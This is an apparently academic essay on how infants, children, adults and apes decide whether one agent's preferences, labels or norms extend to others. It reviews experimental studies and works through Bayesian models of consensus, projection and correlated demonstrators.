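If a woman calls an unfamiliar tool a "dax", a listener can expect other speakers of her language to call it that too. If she says she likes the tool, he has much less reason to expect that others like it. A word's meaning is a convention. People use the word as they do because others use it that way, and nobody would understand a speaker who made up private names for things. People have less reason to share tastes, since two people can like different toys and both be content. It is harder to judge how far other kinds of action generalise. A tool works in much the same way for everyone, but people may use it for different purposes, and the rules of a game apply to all its players, but only while they are playing.

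Flanagan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Is it personal or is it social?*, tested whether preschoolers make these distinctions. Their two studies included 420 children in the United States and China, with an average age of just over 4. Children watched one agent carry out a sequence of actions, then predicted what a new agent would do. The experimenters described the actions in terms of the agent's preferences, labels for objects, what objects are for, or the rules of a game. Only some children saw a sequence that looked random. If children expected the new agent to do the same as the first, the researchers inferred that they had taken the action as shared knowledge.

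The children generalised labels most and preferences least, with object functions and game rules in between. Since the experimenters set the domain by what they said about the actions, the children must already have had some expectations about each domain. In the Beta model, these expectations would correspond to different values of *a*. For example, if *a* were 0.1 for labels, 1 for game rules and 10 for preferences, an observer who had seen one agent choose would predict that the next will do the same with probability 0.92, 0.67 and 0.52, respectively.

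Flanagan and colleagues found that statistical evidence and culture also influenced the children's answers, and that both influences varied with the domain. It makes sense that the influence of statistical evidence would vary. A non-random sequence suggests that the agent acted deliberately, which helps to show that the agent has a preference but does little to predict anyone else's. In a game, the same evidence helps the observer tell a move from a mistake, and once he recognises a move, he can expect other players to make it.

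Culture could affect how readily children generalise preferences by changing how much variation they are used to. Liu and Sun speculate that Western infants may get more training about individual needs than Chinese infants do, because Western culture emphasises individual goals more. If so, American children should be slower than Chinese children to generalise a preference, but there is no obvious reason for the two groups to differ over labels. Preferences also ranked last only relative to the other domains, and preschoolers do expect members of a social group to like the same toys, according to *Consistent but not diagnostic*.

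In a related experiment, Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) tested whether children themselves respond differently to a norm and a preference. For *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, they invited 104 children aged about three and a half to help set up a pretend tea party. The children first said which plate, cup, tea and snack they felt like using. For each item they then watched what they believed was a live video call, in which an adult or a 6-year-old girl rejected three of the options and endorsed the fourth, always one of the less appealing ones. In half of the endorsements the speaker described what "we always use" at such parties, and in the other half what the speaker felt like using that day.

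Children switched from their own choice to the endorsed one in 28% of trials after hearing a norm and in about 19% after hearing a preference. Only the rate for norms was above chance. The adult had somewhat more influence than the girl, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and norms influenced children more than preferences did with both speakers. Deference to adults therefore can't easily explain the result.

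The difference is modest, since children mostly kept to their own choice whatever they heard. The two kinds of endorsement also differed in several ways at once. One was about what "we" always do with a kind of snack, and the other was about what "I" do today with a particular snack. Someone who says what "we always" do is also reporting that many people do it, so the children didn't need to assume that the practice was shared. And a child who copies a norm has not predicted what anyone else will do. Li and colleagues describe an earlier study of prediction, in which 4- and 5-year-olds gave more weight to rules than to other people's preferences, while 7- and 8-year-olds gave more weight to preferences.

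### What infants expect of a second person

Infants seem to assume that people share labels for objects, but not that they share preferences. Liu and Sun cite experiments by Henderson and Woodward (2012) in which 9-month-olds extended an object's label from one person to another but did not extend a preference. Novack, Henderson and Woodward found the same with 12-month-olds when the labels were hand signs.

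Liu and Sun's own experiments show that 13-month-olds can distinguish sharply between one person and another. In the first, 30 infants looked for a total of 27.9 seconds when the familiar actor switched to the other shape, compared with 15.2 seconds when the actor kept to the original shape in its new colour. When a new actor made the same two choices, they looked about equally long (13.7 and 14.7 seconds). In a second experiment with another 30 infants, the difference was smaller for the familiar actor (35.5 seconds against 29.2), and there was again none for the new one. In a third, infants distinguished the old colour from the new, so they had probably not mistaken the recoloured object for the original.

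The new actor may simply have confused the infants. The questions about which object each actor liked partly address this, because most of them came before the new actor had chosen anything. When the familiar actor asked, infants looked at the expected object for 6.4 seconds and at the other for 1.2. When the new actor asked, they looked for 2.0 and 3.0 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance. The label experiments are better evidence against confusion, because infants did extend labels to a new person, which they should not have done if a new person left them without expectations.

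This is the best case for thinking that infants expect tastes to be individual from the start. The case for the opposite view comes from somewhat older infants. In the broccoli tasks of Doan and colleagues, about two thirds of the infants who offered the adult a food chose the one she disliked. Infants who took tastes to be individual, but had missed or forgotten her reaction, should have offered each food about half the time. These infants offered the disliked food more often than that, even though she had just shown them what she liked. This is hard to explain unless their own liking for one of the foods affected what they gave her.

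The two measures probably capture different things. An infant in a looking experiment only has to notice something unexpected, whereas an infant who offers food has to be willing to share it, remember what the adult liked, and pick up the less attractive food while the better one is within reach. A 14-month-old might know that the adult wants broccoli and still reach for a cracker. In that case the offers would overstate how far infants believe that others share their taste.

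Looking time could also miss a weak belief. If an infant thinks it 65% likely that a new person will share the first person's preference, the less likely choice would hardly surprise the infant, who might look no longer at it than at the other. The means and spreads in Liu and Sun's first experiment are consistent with a difference of about 2 seconds for the new actor, compared with nearly 13 for the familiar one. The result is therefore evidence against a strong assumption that everyone is alike, but not against a mild one.

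The experiments also differ in whether the infant would have to generalise a stranger's taste or her own. Researchers could separate this difference from the difference in measures by giving the same infants both tests with the same objects, including some the infants already like.

There are signs that such a comparison would give inconsistent results. Kaminski, Stengelin and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding others' preferences*, cite two failures to replicate the broccoli result with children older than those in the original study. One of them, by Poulin-Dubois and Yott (2018), has the subtitle "Disunity in performance across paradigms". If a child's success on one test of social understanding poorly predicts success on another, neither looking nor offering alone can establish what infants assume.

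### Demonstrations addressed to the learner

György Gergely and Gergely Csibra have proposed that infants also take account of how a demonstrator behaves towards them. In their theory of *natural pedagogy*, an adult who makes eye contact with an infant or uses baby talk signals an intention to teach. An infant who receives these *ostensive* signals should take the adult's subsequent behaviour towards an object as information about the object that holds for everyone, while an infant who only watches from the side should take the same behaviour as information about the adult.

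The theory applies to preferences because a smile at an object can express a personal liking or mean that the object is good. Egyed, Király and Gergely (2013), in *Communicating Shared Knowledge in Infancy*, tested it with 18-month-olds. An adult showed pleasure at one unfamiliar object and disgust at another. She first made eye contact with some infants and greeted them, but reacted without addressing the others. Someone then asked each infant for one of the objects.

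Infants whom the adult had addressed tended to give a different person the object that the adult had liked. Infants whom she had not addressed showed no such tendency with a different person, but those asked by the adult herself did give her the liked object. This last group had noticed and remembered what she liked, so inattention can't fully explain why the unaddressed infants did not extend her liking to someone else. Egyed and colleagues conclude that infants can take the same display of emotion to be about the person or about the object, depending on whether the adult is communicating with them.

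In terms of the Beta model, being greeted would lower *a*, because the infant now expects others to agree with the demonstrator. This is sensible if adults mostly use these signals to pass on common knowledge, but it can mislead infants when an adult makes eye contact and praises a food that most other people dislike.

Critics have asked whether ostensive signals do more than attract attention. Greeting an infant makes it more alert, so it may learn more from whatever comes next without assuming anything about teaching. The evidence concerns *gaze following*, an infant's tendency to look where an adult looks. Szufnarowska and colleagues (2014) found that attention-grabbing behaviour without an ostensive signal could also lead infants to follow an adult's gaze. FORRT's *Is ostension any more than attention?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a successful conceptual replication by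 Gredebäck and colleagues (2018), who conclude that gaze following does not depend on ostensive cues.

Another result closely related to the theory is also in doubt. Yoon, Johnson and Csibra (2008) reported that 9-month-olds remember what an object is when an adult communicates with them about it, and where it is when she does not. Silverstein, Wetermann and colleagues (2018), in *Probing communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants*, failed to replicate this result in two attempts. These findings don't refute Egyed and colleagues, because they concern gaze following and memory for objects rather than generalising a preference. But they weaken the broader theory that makes the preference result plausible, which is a reason to replicate that result directly.

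Liu and Sun's experiments raise a further difficulty that doesn't depend on replications. Their actors looked straight at the infant and said hello before announcing which object they liked. By the theory's criteria, this was a demonstration addressed to the learner, so the 13-month-olds should have expected a new person to like the object too, but they didn't. Defenders can reply that these infants were five months younger, that they were watching a video, or that the words "I like this" mark the statement as personal. The last reply is less convincing for infants who are only beginning to understand speech. It would also mean that the domain can override the manner of a demonstration, so a greeting isn't enough for infants to treat a preference as shared.

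The theory also cannot explain why children offer the adult crackers, a choice that only their own taste favours. When an adult shows delight at broccoli, a child should offer her broccoli whether the child takes the delight to be about the adult or to mean that broccoli is good. In the second case, the child should offer broccoli to everyone else as well.

### The observer as a sample of one

Adults also use their own choices to predict what others will choose. Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a large advertising board, then had them estimate how many of their fellow students would agree to do it. Students who had agreed estimated that about 62% of others would too, while those who had refused estimated about 33%. Ross and colleagues named this the *false consensus effect*, in which people think a choice is more common if they made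 it themselves. The effect is defined by the difference between the two groups' estimates, so people can show it without overestimating how many others agree with them.

The two groups can't both be right, but Dawes (1989) pointed out that two people can reach different estimates without either of them reasoning badly. A student who knows nothing about what other students would do still knows her own choice, which is evidence about theirs, even though it is a sample of one.

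The size of its effect follows from Bayes' rule. Let *p* be the share of students who would wear the board, and suppose that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand. If the share is *p*, the probability that any one student agrees is also *p*. After agreeing herself, the student should therefore weight each possible share by *p*, which makes large shares more plausible than small ones. Her estimate for another student is then

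∫ p × p dp / ∫ p dp = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. This is the same as the earlier formula (*a* + *n*) / (2*a* + *n*) with *a* = 1 and *n* = 1. By the same reasoning, a student who refused should estimate that 1/3 of others would agree. The averages that Ross and colleagues observed, 62% and 33%, are remarkably close to these values.

This reasoning works because most people belong to the majority. If 80% of students would wear the board, then 80% of them will move their estimates in the right direction by consulting their own choice. Averaged over the uniform prior, an observer who uses her own choice has an expected squared error one third lower than an observer who always says 50%. She will do worse on some questions, particularly when people are evenly split.

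People can still project their own tastes too far. An estimate of 90% after a single case may be too high for a taste in music but reasonable for the meaning of a word, so the estimate alone doesn't show that someone has relied too much on her own choice. A better test is whether she gives her own choice more weight than the choice of another person picked at random. Under the uniform prior, someone who says yes and then learns that one randomly picked person said no should return to an estimate of 50%.

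Her own choice should also matter less as she learns about more people. The following table shows what she should estimate if everyone she has asked said yes.

| Others asked, all saying yes | Estimate if she says yes | Estimate if she says no | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% | 33 points |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| 4 | 86% | 71% | 14 points |
| 20 | 96% | 91% | 4 points |

Krueger and Clement (1994) found that people fail this kind of test. In one experiment, participants' own answers influenced their estimates more than another person's answer did. In another, the bias persisted even after participants learned that 20 randomly chosen people had all given the same answer. But when Engelmann and Strobel (2000) paid participants for accurate estimates and gave them representative information about others' choices, participants did not give excessive weight to their own. People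 may be able to use their own case sensibly but not always make the effort to do so.

A person can also give her own case too much weight by counting it many times. Someone who has eaten crackers on a hundred occasions knows a lot about her own taste, but she is still one person. If she treated the hundred occasions as a hundred people, the uniform prior would lead her to expect 99% of others to choose crackers, instead of the 67% that one person's choice supports. The shared model of Lucas and colleagues has a similar problem when tastes differ, because it pools everyone's choices.

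By Dawes's standard, a stranger's choice should get the same weight as one's own if both people are random members of the same population. Infants who project their own liking for crackers but don't extend one stranger's liking to another would therefore be giving too much weight to themselves. This conclusion is tentative because it compares infants' offers with their looking times. Some of the difference may also be justified, since an infant knows her own taste from long experience but has seen the stranger for only a few minutes.

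### When the other agent's taste is known

Observers most clearly overuse their own taste when they keep relying on it after the other agent has shown what she likes. Children appear to grow out of this gradually. Kaminski and colleagues describe a story-based study by Wright Cassidy and colleagues (2005) in which 3-year-olds could predict a character's choice from the character's preference only if it didn't conflict with their own. Four-year-olds could do so even when the preferences conflicted.

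Kaminski and colleagues designed a test that needs almost no language, so they could compare children from different societies with other great apes. They tested 71 children aged 5 to 11: 26 from Leipzig in Germany, 20 from a village in Samoa, and 25 from a Haiǁom community in northern Namibia, whose members were traditionally semi-nomadic hunter-gatherers. They also tested 25 apes (ten chimpanzees and five each of bonobos, gorillas and orangutans).

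Each participant competed for food with an adult human. The participant first watched the competitor choose six times between the participant's favourite and least favourite foods. One competitor always took the favourite and another, on a different day, always took the least favourite. Then the experimenter hid one piece of each food under separate cups, and the competitor took one piece while a screen blocked the participant's view. The participant could then choose either of these cups, one of which was now empty, or a third cup that held a moderately liked food and that only the participant could reach.

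A participant who tracks the competitor's taste should choose the safe third cup when the competitor shares her favourite, and choose her favourite when the competitor doesn't. A participant who assumes everyone shares her taste should choose the safe cup both times, because she expects her favourite to be gone.

| Participants | Safe cup chosen, competitor with same taste | Safe cup chosen, competitor with opposite taste |
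|---|---|---|
| German children | 80% | 33% |
| Namibian children | 65% | 30% |
| Samoan children | 60% | 18% |
| Bonobos | 30% | 14% |
| Chimpanzees | 4% | 12% |
| Gorillas | 6% | 2% |
| Orangutans | 0% | 0% |

Children in all three societies adjusted their choices to the competitor. Kaminski and colleagues had expected German children to show this ability earlier than Samoan children, partly because some Pacific societies consider it improper to speculate about what others think or feel. They found no clear difference. But the children may have been too old for a difference to show, and the groups differed in age, with the Namibian children averaging 8 years and the German children under 6. The children also took the safe cup fairly often when the competitor had the opposite taste and their favourite was almost certainly still there. They may have been cautious, or they may still have had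 some tendency to assume that anyone would take the chocolate.

The apes mostly chose the cup that had held their favourite food, whichever competitor they faced. This isn't what projection predicts, because an ape that assumed the competitor shared its taste should have expected that cup to be empty. It also conflicts with an earlier study by Schmelz, Call and Tomasello (2011), in which chimpanzees chose against their own preference only if a competitor had chosen first, as if they assumed the competitor shared it. Bonobos took the safe cup more often than the other apes, and somewhat more often against the competitor with the same taste, but there were only five bonobos and a few of them made most of these choices.

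The apes might have done better against a member of their own species. They might also have understood that the food was gone but been unable to resist pointing to it. Kaminski and colleagues doubt that choosing the third cup was too difficult for the apes, because in training they chose it immediately after seeing the competitor take their favourite food. They failed when they had to infer the loss from the competitor's preferences.

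## What agreement among demonstrators adds

After seeing one squirrel take discs, an observer learns more about squirrels in general from seeing a second squirrel take them than from seeing the first take more, because two squirrels are unlikely to share the same unusual taste. *Agreement*, in which different demonstrators make the same choice, is therefore better evidence about a kind than repetition by one.

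### One demonstrator twice, or two demonstrators

Diesendruck and colleagues compared agreement with repetition in a study of preschoolers published online in 2013 and in print in 2015. Some children saw one demonstrator select objects, and others saw two demonstrators make the same selection. The selected objects made up 18%, 50% or 100% of those available, as in the experiment by Kushnir and colleagues. The researchers then tested what children thought the demonstrator liked and whether they expected a new agent to like it too. The new agent was either the same kind as the demonstrator or a different kind.

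The lone demonstrator made the same selection twice in a row, so both groups of children saw the selection twice and only the number of demonstrators differed. Otherwise, children who saw two demonstrators would also have seen twice as many objects taken, and might have generalised more for that reason alone.

Children took the lone demonstrator's repeated choices as a sign of only that individual's preference. When two demonstrators agreed, children expected other agents of the same kind to share the preference. They expected agents of a different kind to share it only when the two demonstrators had agreed on objects that made up 18% of those available.

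Children's answers about the demonstrator's own preference did not depend on the contents of the box in the way Kushnir and colleagues had found. Diesendruck and colleagues thought the repetition might be responsible, so they tested another fifty 3- and 4-year-olds, who saw a lone demonstrator choose only once. Across two trials, these children picked the target object an average of 1.22 times in the 18% condition, 0.63 times in the 50% condition and 0.88 times in the 100% condition. Guessing would give about 0.67, and only the 18% condition differed reliably from that.

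The extra group reproduced the effect of scarcity, but not the steady rise that Kushnir and colleagues had reported. The pattern looks more like a yes-or-no judgement that the picks weren't random than a graded inference, although each condition had only 16 to 18 children.

Repetition could hide the effect of scarcity. A blind chooser takes ten targets in a row from a half-and-half box about once in 1,024 attempts, so ten such picks are convincing evidence of a preference too. But this doesn't apply to a box that holds only targets, because a blind chooser would take a target every time.

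Zhao, Baron and Hamlin (2016), in *Using Behavioral Consensus to Learn about Social Conventions in Early Childhood*, made a similar comparison with dances. Children aged 2 to 5 watched a group of Smurf toys in which either four Smurfs each performed the same dance once or one Smurf performed it four times. Then one new Smurf did that dance and another new Smurf did a different one. The experimenter asked the child which of these two they liked more and, later, which had given the right name for an unfamiliar object.

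Two- and 3-year-olds responded similarly to both demonstrations, perhaps because they couldn't remember who had danced. Among 4-year-olds, 76% preferred the Smurf with the new dance after seeing four dancers agree, but only about half did after seeing one dancer repeat itself. Among 5-year-olds, the figures were more than 80% and 44%. The 5-year-olds also accepted the new dancer's name for the object more often after agreement (81%) than after repetition (29%).

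Zhao and colleagues had expected children to prefer the Smurf that followed the convention. They suggest that children may value novelty in a playful setting, or that they had no need to use the dance to work out who belonged to the group. The results show that older children treat agreement differently from repetition, but not that they generalise from agreement, because nobody asked them which dance another Smurf would do. A child who expected every Smurf to do the usual dance might have liked the one that didn't because its dance was unexpected.

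### Merit, kind and individual taste

If two squirrels both prefer discs, they may share a taste common to squirrels, or they may both have noticed that discs are good toys. Only the second explanation gives the observer a reason to expect animals other than squirrels to want discs.

Suppose that a squirrel's preference for discs over flowers, measured as a gap in utility, is the sum of three parts: the merit of discs, which any agent would recognise, a taste that all squirrels share, and the squirrel's own taste. Let these parts have normal distributions with mean zero and variances m², k² and σ². If *n* squirrels show the same preference, and the observer's best estimate of it is *b*, he should expect another squirrel's preference to be

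b × (m² + k²) / (m² + k² + σ²/n)

and that of an agent of a different kind to be

b × m² / (m² + k² + σ²/n)

Agreement raises both predictions because σ²/n shrinks as *n* grows. Scarcity raises them by increasing *b*.

The table gives a new agent's most probable preference if m² and k² are each 0.5 and σ² is 3, so individual taste accounts for three quarters of the variation. In every case, either one demonstrator squirrel took ten discs or two took five each.

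| Demonstrators | Discs in the box | Another squirrel | A different kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One squirrel | 50% | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Two squirrels | 50% | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| One squirrel | 18% | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Two squirrels | 18% | 1.34 | 0.67 |

The prediction for a different kind of agent is highest when two squirrels both choose scarce discs, the same condition in which children generalised to a different kind. A gap of 0.67 means that the agent would choose a disc over a flower about 66% of the time. Scarcity makes it unlikely that the squirrels picked at random, and agreement makes it unlikely that both just have an odd taste. One remaining explanation is that the discs are good in themselves.

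Children's answers do not fully match the model's predictions. After one squirrel takes scarce discs, the model predicts a gap of 0.94 for another squirrel, more than the 0.67 it predicts for a member of a different kind after two squirrels agree. Yet children did not generalise from a lone demonstrator at all. Diesendruck and colleagues also report that children generalised within the kind when two demonstrators agreed, without limiting this to boxes where the objects were scarce. But the model predicts a gap of zero for everyone when the box holds only discs.

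Children may therefore treat agreement as a sign that members of a kind behave alike, somewhat as they would a convention. As the Beta example showed, a second agent's choice is also the first evidence of how much members of a kind vary. The calculation above assumes that this variation is already known.

The observer cannot separate the merit of discs from a taste all squirrels share, however many squirrels agree. In the table, the prediction for an animal of a different kind is always half the prediction for another squirrel. That ratio comes from the values assumed for m² and k², and watching more squirrels would not change it. The observer would have to watch an animal of another kind to test the assumption.

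### Kelley's three kinds of evidence

The social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed in 1967 that people explain behaviour by comparing it across people, objects and occasions. In *The How and What of Why*, McArthur (1972) illustrates Kelley's scheme with John, who laughs at a comedian. *Consensus* is high if almost everyone who hears the comedian laughs. *Distinctiveness* is high if John laughs at hardly any other comedian. *Consistency* is high if John has almost always laughed at this one.

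McArthur gave 64 Yale students short descriptions of 16 responses like John's, each with one of the eight combinations of high and low evidence. The students said whether something about the person, the object, the circumstances or some mixture of these had probably caused each response. Another 23 students answered without the extra evidence. The table shows which explanation each combination with high consistency implies and how often students chose it.

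| Consensus | Distinctiveness | Implied cause | Students who chose it | Without the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The object | 61% | 18% |
| Low | Low | The person | 86% | 24% |
| Low | High | This person's response to this object | 35% | 23% |
| High | Low | Both, and either might be enough | 35% | 23% |

In the last two rows, the students chose "person and object together", which can mean two things. If hardly anyone else laughs at the comedian and John laughs at no one else, his laughter probably comes from something particular to him and this comedian. If everyone laughs at the comedian and John laughs at everybody, the comedian is funny and John is easily amused. When consistency was low, students more often attributed the behaviour to the circumstances, whatever the other evidence.

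A squirrel that keeps taking discs from a mixed box provides evidence of consistency and, because it passes over the flowers, some evidence of distinctiveness. A second squirrel that does the same adds consensus. Under Kelley's scheme, an observer who sees them agree should look for the cause in the discs. But the scheme doesn't account for whether those who agree are all of one kind. In most cases where Diesendruck and colleagues showed children demonstrators who agreed, the children generalised the preference only to others of the demonstrators' kind, which suggests that an observer needs to know who agreed as well as how many.

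Observers often have only some of this evidence. *A closer examination of causal inference* (Orvis, Cunningham and Kelley, 1975) proposes that people expect evidence to follow one of three patterns, which point to an object, a person or a circumstance as the cause. These expectations could help an observer fill in what he hasn't seen, but could also lead him to assume agreement that doesn't exist.

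### Whether adults neglect consensus

Consensus had the smallest effect on whether McArthur's students attributed behaviour to the person or the object. It accounted for 6% of the variance in how often they named the person, compared with 22% for distinctiveness and 16% for consistency. Nisbett and Borgida (1975) went further and argued that people largely ignore consensus. They told students about earlier experiments in which many participants had behaved surprisingly, for instance by failing to help a stranger who seemed to be having a seizure. Learning how common the behaviour was did little to change how the students explained it.

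In *Popular induction*, a chapter from the 1970s, Nisbett, Borgida and colleagues compared this result with Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people neglect base rates when making predictions. Nisbett's group proposed that abstract information, such as a percentage, has less impact than a concrete case.

Other researchers soon found conditions in which people do use consensus. In *Use of consensus information in causal attributions*, Feldman, Higgins and colleagues (1976) showed 60 undergraduates videos of a person choosing a favourite item from an array, and of four other people who agreed or disagreed with the choice. The others' opinions had more influence on students who couldn't see the array. This makes sense, because someone who can inspect the items has less need of other people's opinions. Consensus also had more influence when the opinions came one after another than all at once.

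Herzberger (1979), in *The Attributor's Unprompted Use of Strength and Direction of Consensus Information*, tested whether people use consensus when nobody tells them what it is. She asked 128 students to imagine themselves or an acquaintance in everyday situations, such as deciding whether to lend $40 to a friend who never repays small loans. Separate pilot participants had estimated what most people would do. Students attributed a bad act more to the situation if most people would have done the same (5.82 on a 0–8 scale, against 4.91 if most would not). For good acts, the ratings were almost the same overall. The size of the majority, from 54% to 81%, had no consistent effect, though a majority of 81% should count for much more than one of 54%.

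Wright, Christie and Luus (1990), in *Does group discussion facilitate the use of consensus information*, found that the effect of consensus also depended on group discussion. Consensus affected participants who had spent seven minutes discussing their judgements in a group, but not those who had spent the time thinking alone or reading other people's answers.

The most useful reply for generalising preferences is that consensus may not be a reason to change judgements of the individual at all. Suppose Ana orders the soup, and so does nearly everyone else in the restaurant. An observer might conclude that the soup is unusually good tonight and that Ana has no special liking for soup. Or he might conclude that most people like soup, which would change his prediction for the next diner but not his opinion of Ana. Both responses are compatible with Bayes' rule, and which is better depends on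 what he believed beforehand about soup and diners.

Windschitl and Wells (1997), in *Behavioral Consensus Information Affects People's Inferences about Population Traits*, found the second response. Across two scenarios with 84 participants, consensus didn't change judgements of the person who had acted, but it strongly changed what participants assumed about the average person. Earlier studies that measured only judgements of the person who acted would have missed this effect. Windschitl and Wells doubt that people carry out Bayesian reasoning, but conclude that people don't neglect consensus. Their study concerned traits, but an observer could use the same inference to learn the base rate of a preference from agreement among demonstrators.

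Adults still ignore group information in some decisions. In *Children's and adults' social partner choices are differently affected by statistical information*, Liu, Diesendruck and Xu asked 99 adults and 112 children aged 5 and 6 to choose social partners. The children combined how common a trait was in each group with how often the individual had behaved in a certain way. The adults relied only on the individual's record. A detailed record can justify ignoring the group, but an observer predicting an agent he has never seen has only group information to use.

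### When demonstrators are not independent

Demonstrators who share a household or copy one another provide less evidence about a wider population than the same number of independent demonstrators would. An observer can account for this by using an *effective number* of demonstrators, which is the number of independent ones who would provide as much evidence about the population's average preference.

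If each demonstrator's preference has variance v, the average of *n* independent preferences has variance v/n. If every pair of demonstrators has correlation *r*, the variance of the average is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For *m* independent demonstrators to be equally informative, v/m must equal this variance, which gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With ten demonstrators and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

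| Demonstrators | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/r. If the correlation r is 0.5, a thousand demonstrators are worth fewer than two independent ones. The household formula has the same limit. When household and individual tastes vary equally, members of one household have a correlation of 0.5.

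How much the correlation matters depends on whom the observer wants to predict. When demonstrators agree because of a shared cause, their agreement supports generalising only to agents who share that cause. Suppose ten children at a nursery all like lentil soup because the cook makes it well and serves it every week. For predicting what a child across town who has never eaten there will like, the ten might count as fewer than two independent observations. All ten count for predicting what an eleventh child at the nursery will like, because she eats the same soup.

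A shared cause can be narrow or very broad. If ten squirrels take discs because discs are fun for anything with paws, it would be a mistake to discount their agreement when predicting what a raccoon will take. Norms can have a narrower scope. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, call norms "parochial" when they apply to some groups and not to others. Agreement among members of one group would be good evidence of such a norm, but little evidence about anyone outside the group.

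Young children often fail to allow for dependence between people's judgements, at least when they have to infer what those people have seen. Gelpí, Otsubo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience*, tested 4- and 5-year-olds with two jars of balls, one mostly red and one mostly yellow. In their first experiment, 108 children watched adults look at a ball drawn from one of the jars and say which jar they thought it came from. In one condition each adult in the majority looked at a different ball, and in another they all looked at the same one. Then either another adult disagreed with the majority or the child drew a ball of the opposite colour.

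Three adults who each saw a different red ball give a child much better evidence for the red jar than three adults who all saw the same one. A Bayesian model that had fitted adults' answers in an earlier experiment predicted that children would side with the majority 26 percentage points more often when its members had seen different balls. Children actually did so 1.4 points less often. Those who had drawn a ball of their own sided with the majority only about a quarter of the time, whether or not its members had all seen the same ball. This resembles how people sometimes give too much weight to their own taste.

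In a later experiment without testimony, children's choices did fit the model, so they could probably handle the statistics of the balls. They may have had difficulty working out what evidence each adult's opinion was based on. Gelpí and colleagues describe an experiment by Einav (2018) in which 8- and 9-year-olds preferred an answer that people had reached independently, while 5-year-olds preferred the answer of a group whose members had looked at one another's responses. Younger children may have taken copying as a sign that the person copied was worth following.

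Adults allow for dependence more reliably, but not always. Gelpí and colleagues also cite work on an "illusion of consensus", in which adults give several reports from one source as much weight as reports from several sources. These experiments concern facts, but people could make the same error about tastes. If a second squirrel takes discs only because it saw the first one do so, its choice is evidence that squirrels copy each other. That helps predict what a squirrel will take when it is watching another, but not when it is choosing alone.

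### Choosing whom to watch

An observer who can choose demonstrators should pick ones whose preferences are unlikely to share a cause that applies only to a subgroup. For example, if boys and girls tend to like different toys, an observer who wants to know whether all children like a new toy will usually learn more from asking a boy and a girl than from asking two boys. Suppose the toy preferences of two boys have a correlation of 0.5, while those of a boy and a girl are uncorrelated. The two boys then provide about as much information as 1.3 independent children, compared with two for the boy and girl.

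Noyes and Christie (2016), in *Children Prefer Diverse Samples for Inductive Reasoning in the Social Domain*, tested whether 5- to 7-year-olds choose evidence in this way. Half of the 64 children in the analysis had to find out whether all children liked an unfamiliar toy or had an unfamiliar hormone inside them. On each trial they chose between a more varied pair of children (a boy and a girl, or a Black child and a White child) and a less varied pair. The other half answered similar questions about animals, where one pair might be a lion and a mouse and the other a lion and a tiger.

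| Question | Varied pair chosen |
|---|---|
| Which toys people like | 63% |
| Which hormones people have | 51% |
| Which toys animals like | 34% |
| Which hormones animals have | 44% |

Children chose the varied pair more often than chance only for people's toy preferences. Earlier studies had found that children of this age don't prefer varied evidence about animals, perhaps because they couldn't see its value. Noyes and Christie argue instead that children look for variety where they expect it to matter. Children think boys and girls like different toys, but have no reason to think they differ in the hormones with unfamiliar names used in the experiment.

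The result is unlikely to be due to how easily children could tell the members of a pair apart. Adults who rated the pictures saw a larger difference between the varied and similar pairs for animals than for people, yet children avoided the varied pair when asked about animals' toys, and the researchers could not say why. They also used other studies to infer what children believed about the spread of toy preferences, and did not measure those beliefs in the children they tested. A stronger test would be to ask each child how likely two people are to share a preference, then check whether the child chooses the pair least likely to share one.

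## Which agents count as similar

Every agent belongs to many groups, and the prediction for a new agent depends on which group the observer uses. Philosophers of probability call this the *reference class problem*. For example, an observer who asks a boy and a girl about a new toy has assumed that sex affects which toys children like. He could instead have picked children of different ages or from different towns.

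Suppose the observer wants to know whether a young squirrel in a park likes discs. A survey covered 100 squirrels from the park, of which 30% liked discs, and 200 young squirrels from all over, of which 80% did. Both figures apply to this squirrel, but the first suggests that it doesn't like discs and the second that it does. Averaging them doesn't help, because if 20 of the surveyed squirrels were both young and from the park, all 20 or none of them could like discs without changing either percentage.

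The observer could look for a survey of young squirrels in this park. Hans Reichenbach similarly advised in 1949 using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But narrower classes have fewer agents to learn from, and the narrowest possible class contains only the squirrel whose preference is in question. A hierarchical model eases this trade-off by using evidence from a larger class to inform estimates for a smaller one, although somebody still has to choose which classes to include.

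### Which properties carry over

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked why people can project some properties from a few cases to a whole class, but not others. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, other pieces probably do too. But if one man in a room is a third son, we can't infer that the other men are too. Both inferences go from one member of a class to the rest, so their logical form can't explain why only the first is reasonable.

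Goodman made the problem worse by inventing artificial properties, and we can invent artificial kinds of agent in the same way. For example, we could define a "squoon" as a squirrel that someone observed before today or a raccoon that nobody did. If every squirrel observed before today liked discs, so did every squoon observed before today. The evidence that squirrels like discs therefore seems to support equally well the claim that squoons do, which would mean that the next raccoon observed for the first time will like discs.

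Goodman's solution was to prefer *entrenched* terms, which people have often used in such projections before. This allows "squirrel" and excludes terms for made-up kinds, such as "squoon", but an entrenched term can still be a poor guide to the property at hand. The name of an ethnic group, for example, may be deeply entrenched but reveal little about which games a child enjoys.

Goodman's idea of an *overhypothesis*, a belief about how a property varies within classes, is more useful here. One example is the belief that each bag in a stack holds marbles of a single colour. People expect pieces of the same metal to conduct electricity equally well, but they don't expect men in the same room to have the same birth order. An observer's expectation about how much members of a kind differ in a preference is also an overhypothesis.

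### Similar in what respect

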